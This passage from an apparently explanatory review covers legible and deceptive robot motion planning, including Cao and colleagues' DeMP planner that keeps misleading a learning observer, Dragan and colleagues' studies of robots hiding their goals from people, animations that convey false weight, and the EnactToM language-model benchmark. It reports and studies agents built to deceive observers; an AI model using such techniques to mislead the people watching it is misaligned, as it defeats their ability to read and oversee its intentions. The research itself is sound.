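With the landmark observer, the advantage disappeared in five domains and reversed in four. In Kitchen, the legible planner needed 76 per cent more actions than a planner that was not designed to be legible. MacNally and colleagues attribute this to loops like the one with block A, which postpone the landmarks this observer looks for. LAMA uses landmarks to guide its search, so it happens to suit the landmark observer. The researchers conclude that their planner overfits to observers that reason about cost.

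The ratios measure only how soon the observer recognises the goal. They leave out what the actor must still do to achieve it, including undoing moves it made only to signal the goal. A ratio of 0.44 therefore doesn't mean the robot finished its work in less than half the time.

MacNally and colleagues say that the same planner could conceal a goal if it were given a different target belief, but they find it hard to think of a setting where this would be meaningful with an entirely passive observer. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that the actor gains nothing by hiding its goal from an observer who never acts on its conclusions. That reason wouldn't apply if the observer could act after the journey ends, or remembered the journey when the actor next set out.

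### An observer that learns between journeys

The planners in these tests treat the observer's belief-update rule, U, as fixed. If the observer learns from past journeys, each journey affects both its current beliefs and how it will interpret the next journey.

Suppose the observer starts with the exponential likelihood at β = 1 and gives it the weight of ten past journeys to each room. After each new journey, the observer learns which room the robot reached and adds the robot's first move to the counts for that room. The observer still treats the rooms as equally probable at the start of each journey. The robot always goes to A, and so far it has taken the right aisle every time to suggest B.

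| Past journeys through the right aisle | P(B) after right | P(B) after centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

By the fifth journey, the observer associates the right aisle with robots bound for A, so a robot that avoids it seems more likely to be bound for B. The centre aisle now misleads the observer more than the right aisle does and costs 2 units less. A planner therefore has to track the observer's learned expectations as well as the world and the observer's current belief. A planner that considers only the present journey will keep using the same misleading route until the observer learns to infer the robot's goal from it.

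Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulate this situation on grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 cells with five candidate goals. Their observer is an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences, and they first train it on efficient paths so that it can recognise honest travel. Each journey then has four steps:

1. The actor travels to its true goal.
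2. The observer sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the path and gives each goal a probability.
3. The actor receives those probabilities and adjusts its way of choosing paths.
4. The observer receives the whole path and the true goal, and adjusts its network.

The DeMP planner rewards the actor for reaching its goal while the observer gives that goal a low probability. It also penalises the actor when the observer's probabilities are far from equal, so the score rewards both misleading the observer and concealing the goal. DeMP updates its policy after every journey. After every second journey, it also uses the results of the last two to revise the starting point for those updates.

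Cao and colleagues compare DeMP with an honest agent, two existing methods that keep the goal ambiguous (AM and DEAM), and a "naive" agent that makes only the updates after each journey. They ran 400 journeys in a row and repeated the experiment 100 times. They report the results as graphs and rankings, without exact values. AM worked well at first because the observer had seen only efficient paths, but it kept to much the same route and the observer learned to recognise it. All the alternatives became less deceptive over time, and by the last journey the observer identified their goals early. DeMP kept the probability of the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer.

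In a further test, pirates chased the actor by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most probable. This gave concealment a practical purpose, which it lacked when the observer was passive. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught every kind of actor more often, but the capture rate rose most slowly for DeMP.

The reason for DeMP's success is less clear. Cao and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the second update contains a term that accounts for how the observer will learn. But the update they describe for the actual planner omits this term, and they simplify it further to save computation. DeMP may instead have benefited because its paths spread out over time, while the naive agent's stayed close together. Cao and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the true goal changes from journey to journey or stays the same for a whole run. If it stays the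 same, an observer could learn to name that goal without looking at the path.

### Deceptive motion in front of people

Human studies test the planner's model of the observer, because people don't necessarily infer goals by the rule the planner assumes. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) ran seven studies of a robot that moves towards one of several objects while hiding which one is its goal. The paper extends their 2014 paper, *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, with work on repeated deception.

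The researchers first asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw paths, including deceptive ones, for a simple robot in 11 layouts, most of them with two possible goals. All six volunteers drew a straight line when asked for a typical path, which fits the assumption that observers expect efficiency. For the main layouts, the researchers sorted the volunteers' deceptive paths into four strategies.

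| Strategy | Share of paths |
|---|---|
| Exaggerate the movement towards a decoy | 67% |
| Switch between suggesting the real goal and the decoy | 14% |
| Go directly to the decoy, then to the real goal | 7% |
| Keep both goals plausible for as long as possible | 5% |

Misleading was far more popular than concealment. But the sample is small, and the volunteers said they sometimes changed strategy to try something new, so the percentages don't show what each volunteer would do with only one chance.

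Dragan and colleagues reproduced three of these strategies with the observer model they had used for legibility. Maximising the decoy's probability over the whole path produces exaggeration. Maximising the probability of each goal in turn produces switching, and keeping the two probabilities close produces an ambiguous path. The model can't produce the animator's favourite strategy, in which the robot first lines up with the decoy and then moves straight towards it.

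When the researchers showed the motions to new participants, every motion was significantly more deceptive than a baseline. The model's exaggerated path was almost as deceptive as the animator's, and more deceptive than the switching and ambiguous paths, as the model predicted. This supports the observer model, at least for the direction in which a movement shifts people's beliefs. The researchers measured deception by how little probability participants gave the true goal, and a perfectly ambiguous path should leave that probability at one half, so the result doesn't show that ambiguity is a poor way to conceal a goal.

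In the final study, the robot had to deceive the same observers over repeated games, and the strategy that had worked best in a single encounter stopped working. Fixed strategies thus had the same general weakness against people as against Cao and colleagues' neural network, though the two experiments can't show that people learn as the network does.

Participants also formed beliefs about the robot's intentions, which the model omits. Some refused to believe that a robot could deceive on purpose and found other explanations for its path. Deception could make the robot seem more impressive, but it could also damage trust, especially when people thought it was intentional.

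### Legible motion in shared work

Legible motion is useful only if it helps people do something. In earlier work, Dragan and colleagues used online videos to test whether people could read a robot's goal from legible motion. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) asked 18 people to prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients.

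Every participant worked with three kinds of motion:

- *Functional* motion reached the cup without hitting anything, but could twist and turn on the way.
- *Predictable* motion took an efficient path, as people would expect if they already knew the goal.
- *Legible* motion exaggerated the path to reveal the goal early.

All the movements took the same amount of time, so participants couldn't have responded sooner just because the arm moved faster. The main test used two cups close together, where an efficient reach at first reveals little about which cup the robot is reaching for. The researchers measured how soon the participant identified the cup, how long the task took, and how much of the time the person and robot moved simultaneously. They also asked participants about fluency, trust and comfort.

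Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion, and predictable motion did better than functional motion. Functional motion was at a greater disadvantage than it would be in ordinary use, because its planner gives a different path each time and the researchers deliberately chose the least legible path from a small set. The comparison between legible and predictable motion is more informative, because both came from planners that optimised the path.

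Participants tended to rate whichever motion was easiest to work with as both more legible and more predictable. This conflicts with the theory, which predicts that legible motion looks less predictable because it departs from the efficient path. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study where participants didn't need to infer the goal, and they rated the efficient motion as more predictable. An observer's expectations may therefore depend on their task, whereas the exponential likelihood uses the same costs in both cases.

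Some participants also thought the functional robot was trying to deceive them, although its planner had no model of an observer. In the deception study, some people who watched a deliberately deceptive robot found an innocent explanation for its behavior. An observer model that predicts only which goal people infer would miss both mistakes.

Later studies vary conditions that the early ones held fixed. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) assigns 60 people to watch and correct a robot that puts shapes into holes. The robot's motion is predictable, legible or illegible, and it intends to place the shape correctly in either 25 or 75 per cent of trials. This matters for inverse planning because a movement towards the wrong hole may reveal little about a competent robot's goal but accurately predict what an incompetent one will do. *Intent Representation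 and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) has people carry out an inspection task in a hallway, where they repeatedly meet a robot head-on. Each participant encounters five navigation algorithms. As the title indicates, the effects of legible motion depend on how the planner represents intent and on whether the person is distracted.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) studies a robot arm that infers the goal of the person steering it and helps them reach it. The robot moves in a way that reveals which goal it has inferred, so that the person knows when to let it take over. This reduced people's effort by 27 per cent in tests with a physical robot and by 47 per cent in a simulation study. The person is meant to believe that the robot believes the goal is G, a belief expressed by a formula of nesting depth two. Most of the other human studies involve only depth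 one, because they ask only what the person thinks the robot is trying to do.

### Animations that viewers understand as intended

Participants in these robot studies inferred which object the robot wanted. Chandra and colleagues tested richer inferences, using animations they generated by planning against a simulated viewer. In their kitchen scenes, a robot can help a moving cube of cheese reach a coloured tile, hinder it or ignore it. The viewer's belief that the robot is helping concerns one character's attitude to another's goal, but it still has nesting depth one.

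The researchers generated 20 animations of each relationship with their method and another 20 with an ordinary planner that pursued the robot's goal without regard to viewers. They showed 98 online participants a random selection and asked them to classify each animation as helping, hindering, indifferent or unclear.

| Intended relationship | Viewer-aware planner | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
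| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 75% |

The percentages are the average share of viewers who chose the intended answer. The first two differences are statistically significant. Indifference was easy for both planners to convey, since an ordinary planner often produces scenes in which the characters never interact.

The ordinary planner is a weak baseline because it started from random positions and goals, while the viewer-aware planner could choose where the characters began and even whether the cheese's uncertain moves succeeded. A robot in a real building wouldn't have the storyteller's freedom to make those choices, so the gap between 73 and 6 per cent overstates what it could gain by choosing its actions alone.

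A planner could raise its score with a simulated viewer through behaviour that a person would find absurd, as MacNally and colleagues' robot might by stacking and unstacking the same block. To guard against this, Chandra and colleagues added the possibility that a character is irrational, then rewarded animations that made both characters look rational. They also penalised animations in which the cheese succeeded much more or less often than its normal rate of 60 per cent.

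A second experiment tested whether the planner could make a light box seem heavy by adjusting the movements of a hopping figure that pulled it up a hill. Thirty-five participants watched pairs of animations and chose the heavier box. When neither figure was miming, they chose correctly 97 per cent of the time. When one figure mimed pulling a heavy box, 95.7 per cent thought its light box was heavier than an equally light one, and 68.6 per cent thought it was heavier than a box that weighed five times as much.

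The two experiments together support the claim that one method can convey both true and false information to people. But participants didn't know the figure could mime, so the result applies to viewers who don't expect deception. Chandra and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues (2021, 2022), among others, as evidence that inverse planning can explain the actions people take to influence one another.

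### Nested knowledge in household tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models, rather than people, on *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what others know and believe. It places two or more simulated agents in a household where each has private information, limited access to rooms and only a few messages to send. Its 300 tasks involve deeper nesting, with goals such as "the bowl is on the table, and agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows this".

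A coding agent writes each task for a requested nesting depth of one, two or three. It starts with the formal goal, and a program counts the nested K operators and rejects the task if the count doesn't match the requested depth. The set has 112 tasks at depth one, 79 at depth two and 109 at depth three. The researchers checked 50 tasks by hand and found the depth valid in 49.

To check that a task has a solution, a compiler turns each nested piece of knowledge into a yes-or-no fact, much as RP-MEP does. Agent 1 can make "agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table" true by observing the bowl, and can then make "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows" true by sending a message, which uses part of its message allowance. An ordinary planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves all the task's goals. In a separate trial, every agent gets all the private information. Tasks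 the agents still fail are discarded, because the difficulty would then lie in handling objects rather than tracking knowledge.

Juneja and colleagues tested seven language models, with three attempts per task. They counted a task as successful if the objects ended up in the right state. At the end of each attempt, they asked the agents what their partners knew. The table gives average success rates in per cent on the standard tasks and on a harder set, which the coding agent wrote after seeing more examples of tasks that current models had failed.

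| Model | Standard: task | Standard: questions | Hard: task | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

No model completed any hard task in all three attempts. By the same standard, the models answered about 16 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Averaged over single attempts, they completed about 5 per cent of the hard tasks and answered 45.0 per cent of the questions correctly, so the gap is large by either standard.

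The standard tasks don't show the same pattern. Both Gemini models scored higher on completing tasks than on answering questions, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. Every model scored higher on the hard set's questions than on the standard set's, so the hard set's questions may have been easier. The percentages and error margins fit 40 tasks from each set rather than the full 150. Some attempts by GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were missing and were counted as failures.

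Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on but told nobody until its partner had put the frame on the wrong one. Depth didn't fully explain the difficulty, since models were unreliable at every depth.

The benchmark is a limited test of nested belief because it scores only the state of the objects, so agents can complete a task without producing the nested knowledge in the goal. None of the goals requires a false belief, and agents gain knowledge by seeing a fact or receiving a message, not by inferring a goal from someone's choice of route. The tasks therefore test whether models share information with the right partner in time, which is related to legibility but doesn't depend on expecting others to act efficiently.

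### A comparison still to make

None of these experiments tests a DEL planner and an inverse planner with the same observers. Shvo and colleagues came close in one respect, since they used epistemic planners to compute costs for a probabilistic ranking of goals. But they compared those planners with one another, and the simulated actor wasn't trying to influence the observer.

The layout in which neither side aisle is an optimal route to either room would be a useful test, because the strict event model and inverse planning predict different observer beliefs after the robot takes the left aisle. Researchers could show people this move, then ask how likely each room is to be the robot's goal and whether the robot seems to be working properly. They could also ask what the robot expects the observer to conclude, which would test the nested beliefs that the posterior leaves out. They would need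 to fix the event model's tolerance for waste, β and the threshold for belief in advance, because adjusting them afterwards could make either model fit the answers.
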